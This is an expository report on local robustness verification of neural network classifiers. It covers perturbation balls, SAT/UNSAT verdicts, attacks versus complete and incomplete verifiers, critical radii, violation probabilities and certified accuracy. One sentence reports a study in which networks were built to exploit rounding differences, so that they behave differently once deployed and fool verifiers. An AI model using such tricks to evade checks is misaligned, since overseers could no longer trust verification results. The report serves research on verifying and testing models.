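# The limits of yes-or-no robustness checks for neural networks: no measure of degree, and high cost when adversarial examples are rare

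## What a local robustness check asks

A neural network is locally robust at a particular input if no small change to that input changes the network's answer. Researchers have known since about 2013 that networks with excellent scores on ordinary test data often lack this property. For example, a change to a photograph that no person would notice can make the network name a different object. A local robustness check is a computation that searches, for one input, for either such a change or a proof that none exists. It belongs to neural network verification, the field concerned with proving mathematical statements about what trained networks do.

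A local robustness check gives a yes-or-no answer. Critics have argued since 2018 that this answer gives too little information for many purposes and can take too much computation to get. How far they are right depends on details of the check that are easy to confuse, so the definitions come first.

### From one image to a region of images

Take a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network outputs ten class scores, one per digit, and predicts the digit with the highest score. Suppose that for a certain image of a 7 it gives "7" a score of 5.2, "9" a score of 4.0, and every other digit a lower score, so it predicts 7.

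Now let every pixel brighten or darken by up to 0.1. The images within reach form the perturbation ball of radius ε = 0.1 around the original. In general, the ball around an input $x_0$ contains every input within distance ε of it, in a stated norm, which is a rule for measuring distance. The rule in this example is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel:

$$B = \{x : \max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon\}$$

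Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, list the common alternatives: the sum of the changes (ℓ1), the straight-line distance (ℓ2), and the number of pixels that change (ℓ0). Changing the norm changes the set of images and possibly the answer. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also exclude from the ball any point with a pixel value below 0 or above 1, because it is not a valid image.

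Suppose one image in the ball still clearly looks like a 7 to a person, but the network gives it 4.6 for "7" and 4.9 for "9", and so answers 9. That image is an adversarial example, or counterexample, which is an input in the ball that gets a different prediction from the original image. The network is locally robust at the original image exactly when the ball contains no counterexample.

There are too many images to check one by one. With 256 levels of brightness, each pixel can take at least 26 values within the ball, so the ball around a single image contains more than $10^{1100}$ images. (Verifiers usually treat brightness as continuous, which makes the number infinite.) Global robustness requires the same check around every possible input, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that global verifiers cannot yet handle networks as large as local ones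 can. The usual substitute is to check the balls around a set of sample inputs.

### The property function and the two forms of the question

It helps to compress the ten scores into one number. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Verification of Neural Networks*, do this with a property function $s(x)$, which is at least 0 exactly when $x$ is a counterexample. For a classifier with class scores $z_i(x)$ and original prediction $c$, it is the best other class's score minus the original class's score:

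$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne c} \, \big(z_i(x) - z_c(x)\big)$$

The original 7 has $s = 4.0 - 5.2 = -1.2$. The altered one has $s = 4.9 - 4.6 = 0.3$.

Papers differ on two conventions. In this formula, an exact tie between classes counts as a violation, whereas Tjeng and colleagues require another class to score strictly higher. They also compare the network's output with the image's true label instead of the network's prediction for the original image. If the network misclassifies the original image, that unaltered image is therefore already a counterexample under their definition.

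With $s$ in hand, the check has two equivalent forms. One asks whether a counterexample exists:

$$\text{Is there some } x \in B \text{ with } s(x) \ge 0\,?$$

The other asks whether the network is robust:

$$\text{Does every } x \in B \text{ have } s(x) < 0\,?$$

The two questions always have opposite answers, and the sign of the largest value that $s$ takes in the ball determines both.

Property functions also apply outside image classification. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. The inputs are the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. The engineer chooses the range of situations that forms the allowed region, and $s(x) \ge 0$ means the advice would lead to a collision.

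The answer also depends on the radius ε. Izza and Marques-Silva describe a toy classifier that takes one number as input and, after rounding, predicts class 1 whenever that number is at least 0.695. At the input 0.7 it predicts class 1. With ε = 0.1, the ball around 0.7 runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and contains points that the classifier puts in class 0, so the classifier is not robust at 0.7. With ε = 0.001, the ball runs from 0.699 to 0.701 and every point in it is in class 1, so the classifier is robust.

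*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists four questions about the same ball. Besides the yes-or-no question, researchers can ask how large the radius can be without the ball containing an adversarial example, which adversarial example causes the network's worst error, and how likely a random perturbation is to produce an adversarial example.

### What each outcome entitles a reader to believe

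A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a ball holds no counterexample. A run can end in three ways, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes as 1 for a proof of robustness, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. The first two results are more commonly called UNSAT and SAT, names from logic that newcomers tend to read backwards. The verifier checks whether any input in the ball meets the conditions for a counterexample. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that one does, so the network is not robust on that ball. UNSAT means that none does, so the network is robust there.

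A SAT answer means that the ball contains at least one counterexample. The answer should come with that counterexample, so that anyone can check it by running the network on that one input. The check is worth doing because verifiers sometimes answer SAT wrongly. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) ran five leading verifiers on 225 problems that all had a mathematical proof of robustness, and several of the verifiers answered SAT on some of them. One way to provoke the error was to set ε to 0.999 times the exact radius at which the first counterexample appears.

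Rounding error can decide the result this close to the boundary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the field's annual contest therefore re-run the network on each submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the input meets the specification exactly but the output misses it by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a rival that answered UNSAT.

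UNSAT is a much stronger claim because it covers every input in the ball and leaves no probability of failure there. It has no witness that a reader could check by running the network once, so the reader has to rely on the verifier being sound, meaning that whatever it certifies is true. Even a sound verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, while a deployed network computes with rounded numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. They built networks that exploit this gap to behave differently once deployed, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. An UNSAT answer also does not cover a larger ε or any other image.

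The third outcome is no answer, which happens when the program runs out of time, crashes, or reports "unknown". The ball may then contain no counterexamples or many. In the contest, a correct answer earns 10 points whether it is SAT or UNSAT, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

### Attacks, incomplete verifiers and complete verifiers

The methods for running the check differ in which of these outcomes they can establish.

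An attack is a search for a counterexample. The usual kind follows gradients: it computes how $s$ would respond to a small change in each pixel, changes the pixels in the direction that raises $s$, moves the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If $s$ reaches 0, the attack has established SAT. A failed search establishes nothing, because the best value it found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that people often infer robustness from a failed search, and that this inference is invalid. It would need a further assumption, such as that counterexamples fill at least a known share of the region or that the search was exhaustive. Tjeng and colleagues recall several defences that looked successful when published but that new attacks later broke. Attacks take little computation, though, and according to *SoundnessBench*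 (2024) verifiers often run one before starting on more demanding methods.

An incomplete verifier computes an upper bound on $s$ over the whole ball by carrying ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer. If the upper bound is below 0, no counterexample can exist, and the verifier has established UNSAT. But the bound is usually too high. Suppose $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and the network computes $a - a$. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges doesn't track that the two terms are the same number, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. Such overestimates build up as the ranges pass through the network. If the verifier reports that $s$ is at most 0.4 in the ball around the 7, the true maximum could be 0.3, in which case there is a counterexample, or −0.5, in which case the network is comfortably robust there. *FAME* (2026) calls this the "don't know" state,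 in which the property may well be true but the bounds are too loose to prove it. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, it becomes more common as networks get deeper and ε gets larger.

A complete verifier always returns SAT or UNSAT if it has enough time. Tjeng and colleagues built one by translating the network exactly into a problem for a general-purpose solver. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes another approach, which places an incomplete method inside branch and bound, a procedure that keeps splitting the problem into smaller parts until the bounds on each part are tight enough.

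For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved the network robust around all the others. This percentage counts the images whose balls contain at least one counterexample. It doesn't measure how much of any ball the counterexamples fill.

That definition depends on the verifier having "enough time." Under a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues observe, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of its cases. It can still resolve more of them if given more time.

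The word "complete" is used in two senses. Szász and colleagues call a method complete if it answers "robust" whenever the network is robust. An attack that declares the network robust after every failed search meets this definition, because on a robust ball every search fails. It is not sound, however, because a search can also fail when an adversarial example exists. In the stronger sense, a complete method answers correctly whether or not the network is robust.

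### The two complaints

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb and colleagues, 2018 preprint, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019) names two drawbacks of the yes-or-no check. Once the check has found a counterexample, it gives "no notion of how robust a network is". It also "creates a computational problem whenever no counterexamples exist", because formally proving their absence can take a great deal of computation and, at the time, was infeasible for networks of the size that many applications used.

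Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Training such a network to be perfectly robust is almost certainly infeasible, so a check would find counterexamples. Even if a perfectly robust network existed, it would probably be too large for anyone to prove that it was robust. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe to put on the road.

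The second complaint, as Webb and colleagues state it, concerns balls with no counterexample. It does not cover balls where counterexamples exist but are so rare that a random perturbation would almost never hit one. In such a ball the correct answer is SAT, and a single counterexample establishes it without any proof about the rest of the ball. Finding one may take a lot of computation when they are rare, but that needs its own argument, which Webb and colleagues do not supply. They discuss rarity as an obstacle to their own alternative, which estimates the probability of a violation by random sampling. The smaller that probability, the more samples a plain estimate needs.

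Rarity also matters to the first complaint, that yes-or-no checks give no measure of degree. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a SAT answer does not show whether a system violates the required property almost always or only in extremely rare edge cases. This objection would hold even if every check finished in a second.

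## What one counterexample leaves unsaid

A yes-or-no verdict depends only on whether the ball contains a counterexample. How robust the network is depends on other features of the counterexamples: the share of the ball they fill, the distance from the original input to the closest one, or how wrong the network's scores become at worst, as measured by the largest value of $s$ in the ball. Two networks can differ greatly in all of these and still get the same verdict, because both have at least one counterexample.

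Size, nearness and severity correspond to the three graded questions on Zhao's list. Papers do not always use these words the same way. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) calls a failure more severe when it appears at a smaller perturbation, which counts as nearness in this report.

Nobody disputes the premise about the verdict, because it only restates the definition of the check. The premise about degree is a claim about what people need to know, and security researchers have a serious objection to it. The importance of the argument also depends on how different two cases with the same verdict can be, and we can calculate this with a small example.

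### A classifier that adds up 784 pixels

Replace the deep network with a classifier that adds up the 784 pixel values of a digit image and a constant $b$:

$$s(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{784} + b$$

Every pixel has weight 1. The classifier predicts one class when the score $s$ is below 0 and the other class otherwise. An image $x_0$ with $s(x_0) = -m$ has a clean margin of $m$, the amount by which the score must rise before the prediction changes. If each pixel $i$ changes by $\delta_i$, the new score is $-m$ plus the sum of all the $\delta_i$.

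With ε = 0.1, and ignoring the rule that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the worst perturbation brightens every pixel by 0.1, which raises the score by 784 × 0.1 = 78.4. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to explain why adversarial examples exist. Many changes, each too small to notice, add up to one large change in the score. Any image with a margin of 78.4 or less therefore gets the verdict "counterexample found", whether its margin is 1, 5 or 70.

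Suppose instead that each pixel changes by an independent random amount, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Each change has mean 0 and variance $0.2^2/12 = 1/300$. Variances of independent amounts add, so the total shift across 784 pixels has variance 784/300 ≈ 2.61 and a standard deviation of about 1.62, which is tiny compared with the worst-case shift of 78.4.

A sum of this many independent terms closely follows the normal curve near its centre. A margin of 1 is 0.62 standard deviations away, and a random shift exceeds it about 27% of the time. A margin of 5 is 3.09 standard deviations away, which gives about 0.1%. A margin of 70 is 43 standard deviations away, where the normal curve is no longer a reliable guide. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed upper limit instead. For independent terms with average 0, where term $i$ always lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$, it states

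$$P\Big(\sum_i \delta_i \ge t\Big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i (b_i - a_i)^2}\right)$$

Each term has a range of width 0.2, so the denominator is 784 × 0.04 = 31.36. With $t = 70$ the bound is $\exp(-9800/31.36) = \exp(-312.5)$, or about $2 \times 10^{-136}$, and the true probability is even smaller.

| Clean margin | Verdict at ε = 0.1 | Change per pixel at the nearest counterexample | Highest $s$ in the ball | Violation probability |
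|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | counterexample found | 0.0013 | 77.4 | about 27% |
| 5 | counterexample found | 0.0064 | 73.4 | about 0.1% |
| 70 | counterexample found | 0.0893 | 8.4 | below $10^{-135}$ |

Random noise changes the prediction for the margin-1 image about one time in four, but in practice would never change it for the margin-70 image.

The counterexample returned with the verdict may not help much either. A gradient attack on this classifier raises every pixel by the full 0.1, so it returns the same perturbation in all three cases. Strong attacks nearly always use their whole perturbation budget, according to *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2022). Running the classifier on the returned image would give the score there, but it would not show how many other counterexamples the ball contains or how near the closest one is.

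Size, nearness and severity all put the images in the table in the same order, but they don't always give the same ranking. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) point to the extreme case of a classifier that reads only one pixel. If that pixel has weight 1 and the image has a margin of 0.05, the nearest counterexample is at distance 0.05, and a random perturbation with ε = 0.1 reaches the counterexamples a quarter of the time. For a classifier that adds up all 784 pixels, an image with a margin of 39.2 also has its nearest counterexample at distance 0.05, yet Hoeffding's inequality puts its violation probability below $10^{-42}$. In *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, Downing and Bultan (2023) object to using distance alone because it doesn't measure how densely the counterexamples fill the region. Anyone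 who wants a measure of degree therefore has to choose between size, nearness and severity.

### Why the gap grows with dimension

With $n$ pixels, all of weight 1, the worst shift is $n\varepsilon$. The standard deviation of the random shift is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$, and so

$$\frac{\text{worst shift}}{\text{standard deviation of random shift}} = \frac{n\varepsilon}{\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}} = \sqrt{3n}$$

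The ratio is about 48 for 784 pixels, and 672 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel. It is this large because the worst perturbation moves every term in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel out. The ratio does not depend on the radius ε, so using a smaller ball does not reduce it.

Unequal weights reduce the ratio, which is $\sqrt{3}$ times the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This equals $\sqrt{3n}$ when the weights are equal and $\sqrt{3}$ when only one pixel has a nonzero weight. Franceschi and colleagues proved that for weights pointing in a random direction, the ratio still grows with the square root of the dimension.

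*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks are far from linear between an image and its adversarial version. The straight line from one to the other crossed many regions in which the network computes different linear functions. This contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow's explanation. The square-root gap can still hold, because Franceschi and colleagues assume only that the decision boundary, the surface on which the prediction changes, is roughly flat near the image. They tested their formula on VGG-19, a deep image classifier, using 200 photographs. It accurately predicted how much noise it took to change the class of 1.5% of the noisy copies.

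Trained networks that fail equally under attack can also differ in how often random noise changes their answers. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One had ordinary training and the other was trained on images with random noise added. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, reduced both to 0.0% accuracy. Under uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value, the ordinary network kept the right answer for an average of 61.65% of perturbations and the noise-trained one for 82.32%, counting only images they classified correctly without noise. With noise of up to 0.03, their average failure rates were about 2.4% and 0.9%, respectively.

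*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* reports a much wider spread within a single network, which takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. The network violates 172 of the 500 properties in its test set, so a verifier gives all 172 the same SAT verdict. Random sampling easily found violations of some of these properties, but for eight others, ten billion random samples contained none.

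### The objection that an attacker needs only one

An attacker who knows the weights of the 784-pixel classifier can find a counterexample for the margin-70 image in one step. The violation probability of less than $10^{-135}$ offers no protection, because attackers don't choose perturbations at random. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. They advise evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as the best attack requires. They also apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence must withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

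On this view, the difference in size between two non-empty sets of counterexamples is irrelevant. The objection also applies to the networks that Zhang and colleagues compared, where training on noise more than halved the failures from small random noise but gave no protection against AutoAttack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) similarly argues that scores against any fixed attacker matter only to the extent that the attacker would find the adversarial examples that exist.

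Carlini and colleagues also argue for worst-case analysis where there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the results would almost always look the same as those of a system that never fails. If a strong adversary tries to cause a failure and cannot, that is good evidence that chance will not cause one either. This is a good argument for looking for the worst case, but an adversary's success does not show that chance failures are common, as the margin-70 image illustrates.

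There are three replies to the objection, and they do not all work equally well.

**Many perturbations come from chance.** Rain, sensor noise and image compression are not aimed at a network's weak points. Zhao associates worst-case questions with security, and the probability of failure with reliability and safety, where it can be enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. Carlini and colleagues themselves doubt that real attackers have much financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs, although researchers often cite that threat. They also accept that when an attack is very unlikely and errors on adversarial inputs do little harm, it may be wrong to give up any ordinary accuracy for robustness. This reply succeeds where there is no attacker, provided that someone can say which perturbations are likely, which is itself difficult.

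**Attackers differ in effort and access.** Carlini and colleagues distinguish attackers by their goals, their knowledge and what they can change. Some know every weight, while others can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The weakest attacker tries random perturbations, and the violation probability is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) interpret it this way in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. On the margin-5 image, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts would succeed, while on the margin-70 image there is almost no chance.

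Some attackers have partial control, which puts them between random guessing and full knowledge. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses an attacker who can choose the best perturbation, but only within a random subspace of the inputs. If the classifier is linear and the subspace has 1% of the input dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times the worst-case distance. This makes the attack considerably harder, though the paper adds that a person might still not notice a perturbation of that size.

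Olivier and Raj turned this kind of restriction into a measurement called adversarial sparsity. They start from a random perturbation that moves every input value up or down by the full ε. A strong attack then resets a growing number of randomly chosen values until it finds a counterexample, and they record how many values it needed. A larger number suggests that there are fewer counterexamples. If counterexamples were scattered at random among these extreme perturbations, each additional value needed would mean roughly half as many of them.

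They applied the measure to CIFAR-10 defences that strong attacks had already reduced to 0% accuracy. An undefended network needed 56.8 free values on average. Compressing the image as a JPEG before classification raised the average to 80.9, and smoothing the image raised it to 77.7. Feature squeezing, another way of simplifying the input, reached only 60.1, which they count as no gain. When they measured perturbations by straight-line distance instead, none of the defences helped significantly. Defences that removed some counterexamples had therefore been labelled "broken" along with those that removed practically none.

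*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 critique of published defences, states that robustness has not increased if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* would assume that any attacker at least knows the network's design and training method and can submit inputs. Keeping the weights secret may not help. Carlini and colleagues note that an adversarial example built against one network often fools another, so an attacker can develop examples on a substitute network. This reply therefore works only where something outside the attacker's control enforces the limit, which is not the case for computing time.

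**Developers must compare imperfect models.** Downing and Bultan point out that if two networks both fail the check at the same input and radius, the verdict gives no reason to prefer either. In their example of self-driving cars, any car that moves could crash, so the useful question is how often it will crash and how badly.

The percentage of test images that pass a yes-or-no check does not measure how many harmful perturbations surround each image. Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Every image still fails the check because 1% remain, so the defence scores 0%, the same as no defence at all. A defence that works perfectly on half the images and does nothing for the rest would score 50%. A developer who saw only these scores would discard the 99% defence, even though a second defence might remove the remaining 1%. This argument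 applies even when the eventual threat is an attacker, because it concerns how people find better models before they deploy one.

The objection still holds for a deployed system, such as a malware filter, that faces a capable attacker who needs to succeed only once. A low violation probability is no reassurance in that case. Olivier and Raj accept much of this and conclude that accuracy under attack should probably remain the main measure for comparing strong defences.

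But even in that setting, the objection shows only that size is not worth measuring. Carlini and colleagues give two graded definitions of robustness: the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the worst loss within a fixed perturbation budget. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* also concedes that with an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. A yes-or-no answer would be all a defender needs only if the attacker truly could not exceed ε and every misclassification were equally bad. Carlini and colleagues describe the usual norm limits as a poor match for real threats, so the first condition will rarely hold.

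### What "proved robust" leaves out

A proof of robustness shows that the ball contains no adversarial examples, but not how close the network came to failing. In the 784-pixel example, images with margins of 79 and 400 are both proved robust at ε = 0.1, though the highest $s$ in the ball is −0.6 for the first and −321.6 for the second. At ε = 0.101, the worst shift is 79.2, which is enough to change the prediction for the first image. The second stays robust until ε reaches about 0.51.

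A network can become less robust outside the ball that a proof covers while a developer works to improve its robustness inside. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* followed an MNIST network through 100 rounds of training with a method designed to make it provably robust at radii up to 0.1. At several stages, the paper estimated the violation probability around 50 test images for three radii. Violations became rarer at ε = 0.2 during training, but at ε = 0.3 they started to become more common after about 20 rounds, a change that proofs at ε = 0.1 could not have revealed.

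Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success rate against the size of the perturbation, up to the size at which the attack always succeeds. A verifier can likewise repeat its check at a series of radii. For a single image, the verdict changes at the critical radius, so a series of yes-or-no answers can measure how robust the network is on that image.

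## Graded measures that keep the worst case

Repeated checks can answer the complaint about degree, because a counterexample in one ball also lies in every larger ball around the same image. As ε grows, the verdict therefore changes from "proved robust" to "counterexample found" once and never changes back. The radius where it changes is the critical radius, the largest ε for which the ball holds no counterexample (strictly, the upper limit of such values):

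$$\varepsilon^*(x_0) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : s(x) < 0 \text{ for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

The distance $\varepsilon^*$ from the original image to its nearest counterexample is a graded measure of robustness. It still keeps the worst-case guarantee, because no perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ can change the prediction.

### Finding the critical radius by binary search

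Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, describe the search as a short algorithm. It starts with a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit large enough for the ball to contain a counterexample. The verifier checks the radius halfway between them. That radius becomes the new lower limit if the verifier proves robustness, or the new upper limit if it finds a counterexample. The search stops when the limits are closer together than a chosen tolerance.

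Liu and colleagues started from an upper limit of 0.256 with a tolerance of 0.001. With those settings, the search runs as follows on an image whose critical radius is 0.0893, like the margin-70 image in the 784-pixel example:

| Call | ε checked | Verdict | Critical radius lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 | counterexample found | 0 and 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.064 | proved robust | 0.064 and 0.128 |
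| 3 | 0.096 | counterexample found | 0.064 and 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.080 | proved robust | 0.080 and 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.088 | proved robust | 0.088 and 0.096 |
| 6 | 0.092 | counterexample found | 0.088 and 0.092 |
| 7 | 0.090 | counterexample found | 0.088 and 0.090 |
| 8 | 0.089 | proved robust | 0.089 and 0.090 |
| 9 | 0.0895 | counterexample found | 0.089 and 0.0895 |

The search returns 0.089, the largest radius the verifier proved safe. Each call halves the remaining interval, so a result ten times as precise needs only three or four more calls. But the calls can be slow. On a network of only about 100 neurons, a complete verifier took Liu and colleagues an average of 11 seconds per call, or more than a minute and a half for nine calls on one image.

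A timeout interrupts the halving because it does not show which half of the interval contains the critical radius. If the fifth call, at 0.088, times out, the search can try 0.084 or 0.092 instead, and an answer at either radius still narrows the interval. But if every call between 0.080 and 0.096 times out, the search ends with an interval 16 times as wide as the tolerance. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, report the lower end of such an interval as a conservative estimate and call the interval's width the verification gap. They found that radii close to the critical one are the hardest to settle, and a binary search makes most of its calls there.

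To save time, they ran two calls at once, at radii that divide the interval into thirds. If the call at the smaller radius finds a counterexample, or the call at the larger one proves robustness, the other call is unnecessary. On small MNIST networks, with an hour allowed per call, this cut the average time per image from about 2.7 hours to 1.9.

Weaker methods can still give lower and upper limits on the critical radius. An incomplete verifier gives a lower limit, because the critical radius is at least as large as any radius it proves safe. An attack that finds a counterexample gives an upper limit, because the nearest counterexample is no farther away than the one it finds. On their small network, Liu and colleagues found that the radii from an incomplete verifier were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones, excluding images for which it proved nothing. On a larger convolutional network,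 several days of computation did not produce the exact radii.

They also found that images a network classifies correctly tend to have much larger critical radii than images it gets wrong, including adversarial examples. On the convolutional MNIST network, rejecting every image with a proved radius below 0.01 removed 75% of the ordinary misclassified images and all the adversarial examples from two strong attacks, along with 3% of the correctly classified images. They used many measured radii to choose that threshold, but applying it to a new image takes a single yes-or-no check at ε = 0.01.

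### From one image to a test set

A critical radius describes a network at one image. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed two early ways of combining the radii of many images. For a threshold ε and an image $x_0$ drawn at random from the data, their adversarial frequency is

$$\varphi(\varepsilon) = P\big(\varepsilon^*(x_0) \le \varepsilon\big)$$

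and their adversarial severity is

$$\mu(\varepsilon) = E\big[\varepsilon^*(x_0) \,\big|\, \varepsilon^*(x_0) \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The frequency is the share of images that have a counterexample within ε. The severity is the average critical radius of those images, so a smaller value is worse.

Suppose five test images have critical radii of 0.02, 0.04, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.30. At ε = 0.1, three of the five have a counterexample, so the adversarial frequency is 60%. The adversarial severity is the average of those three images' radii, (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.09)/3 = 0.05.

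Both names are easy to misread, because frequency is a share of images, not of perturbations, and severity is an average distance that doesn't measure how wrong the network's scores become.

The more common measure today is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at a fixed ε. In the example it is 40%, assuming the network classifies all five images correctly and the verifier settles every case. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, point out that this measure is 1 minus the adversarial frequency. (The two must treat misclassified images in the same way for this to hold exactly.)

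Certified accuracy can take many values across a test set, but each image counts only as a pass or a fail. If a second network has critical radii of 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.30 on the same five images, its certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 is also 40%. Its adversarial severity, Bastani's second measure, is 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the first network. Certified accuracy does not reflect this difference.

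Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, because an incomplete verifier fails to certify some robust images. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes how to bracket the true figure, using the share of images that a verifier certifies as a lower limit and the share on which a strong attack fails as an upper limit. For one MNIST network, the upper limit was 48%. A fast verifier certified 14% of the images, and a slower, more precise one certified only 22%, partly because it often failed to finish. Running the fast verifier first and the slow one on the remaining images certified 36%.

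An attack can distort a measure in the opposite direction, as Bastani and colleagues found. Their method looks for the nearest counterexample only in the region around the image where the network computes a single linear function, and only for the class with the second-highest score. The true nearest counterexample may lie elsewhere, so the method can overstate the distance to it and understate the adversarial frequency. Even so, for changes of up to 20 of the 255 brightness levels, their method gave an adversarial frequency of 7.15% on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, compared with 1.32% from an earlier attack.

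They then trained the network further on counterexamples from the earlier attack. This reduced the frequency measured by that attack by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but the frequency measured by their own method fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%. The network had mostly learned to resist one way of searching for counterexamples. Training on examples from their own method reduced the frequency measured by that method to 5.03%.

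### Robustness distributions

Certified accuracy and Bastani's two measures all summarise the same list of critical radii, and all require choosing ε first. Bosman and colleagues keep the whole list and call it a robustness distribution. They measured it for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and leaving out the images each network misclassified. This gave 2,301 network-image pairs. For each pair, they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399.

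Which network looked better depended on the choice of ε. At ε = 0.012, a value that other studies often use, a network labelled "net" was robust on 100% of its training images and one labelled "relu_4_1024" on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. Certified accuracy at only one of these radii would not have shown the reversal.

Some of the variation in critical radius comes from the images themselves. An image with a large critical radius on one network tended to have a large one on the others too, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the images ranked in the same order on two networks. Yet the distributions of critical radius for training and test images did not differ significantly on any of the 12 networks.

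Bosman and colleagues also tested whether the distributions share a shape. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. Most values in such a distribution are fairly small and a few are much larger. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported a normal distribution for most of their networks. If the shape were known, the radii of a few dozen images would be enough to predict how many others are very easy to attack, which would save a great deal of computation.

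Failing to reject the log-normal shape does not confirm it, especially with at most 100 images in each sample. Kielhöfer (2024), in *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, used about 1,000 images for each of three MNIST networks and concluded that the distributions are close to, but not exactly, log-normal. Estimates that assumed the log-normal shape agreed with assumption-free ones only about 80% of the time.

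The 2025 paper extends a 2023 workshop study, and its later experiments further narrow where the log-normal result holds. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the MNIST designs on adversarial examples, and the resulting distributions mostly failed the test for log-normality. For one traffic-sign network, however, the version with ordinary training failed and the adversarially trained versions passed. Convolutional networks showed no general pattern. So many verifier calls on the larger networks returned no answer that the true shape of their distributions remains uncertain. The log-normal result is therefore best read as a finding about small, fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training.

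The distributions of critical radii are useful whatever their shape, because they can show changes that a single certified accuracy cannot. On the retrained MNIST networks, for example, adversarial training increased the critical radii across the whole range of images, including those that were already the most robust.

Kielhöfer and colleagues summarize the distribution of critical radii in one number, the robustness margin. The user chooses what share of images may fail, such as 5%, and the margin is the largest ε at which no more than that share has a counterexample. By this measure "net" and "relu_4_1024" are equally robust, although the average critical radius of "relu_4_1024" is more than 1.7 times that of "net".

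### The worst-case margin

For a fixed ε, the highest value of $s$ in the ball is another graded measure, as in the 784-pixel example:

$$M(\varepsilon) = \max_{x \in B} s(x)$$

Maleki and Adibi define the worst-case margin separately for each wrong class and certify an image when all the values are negative. As ε grows, the margin never decreases, and it reaches 0 at the critical radius.

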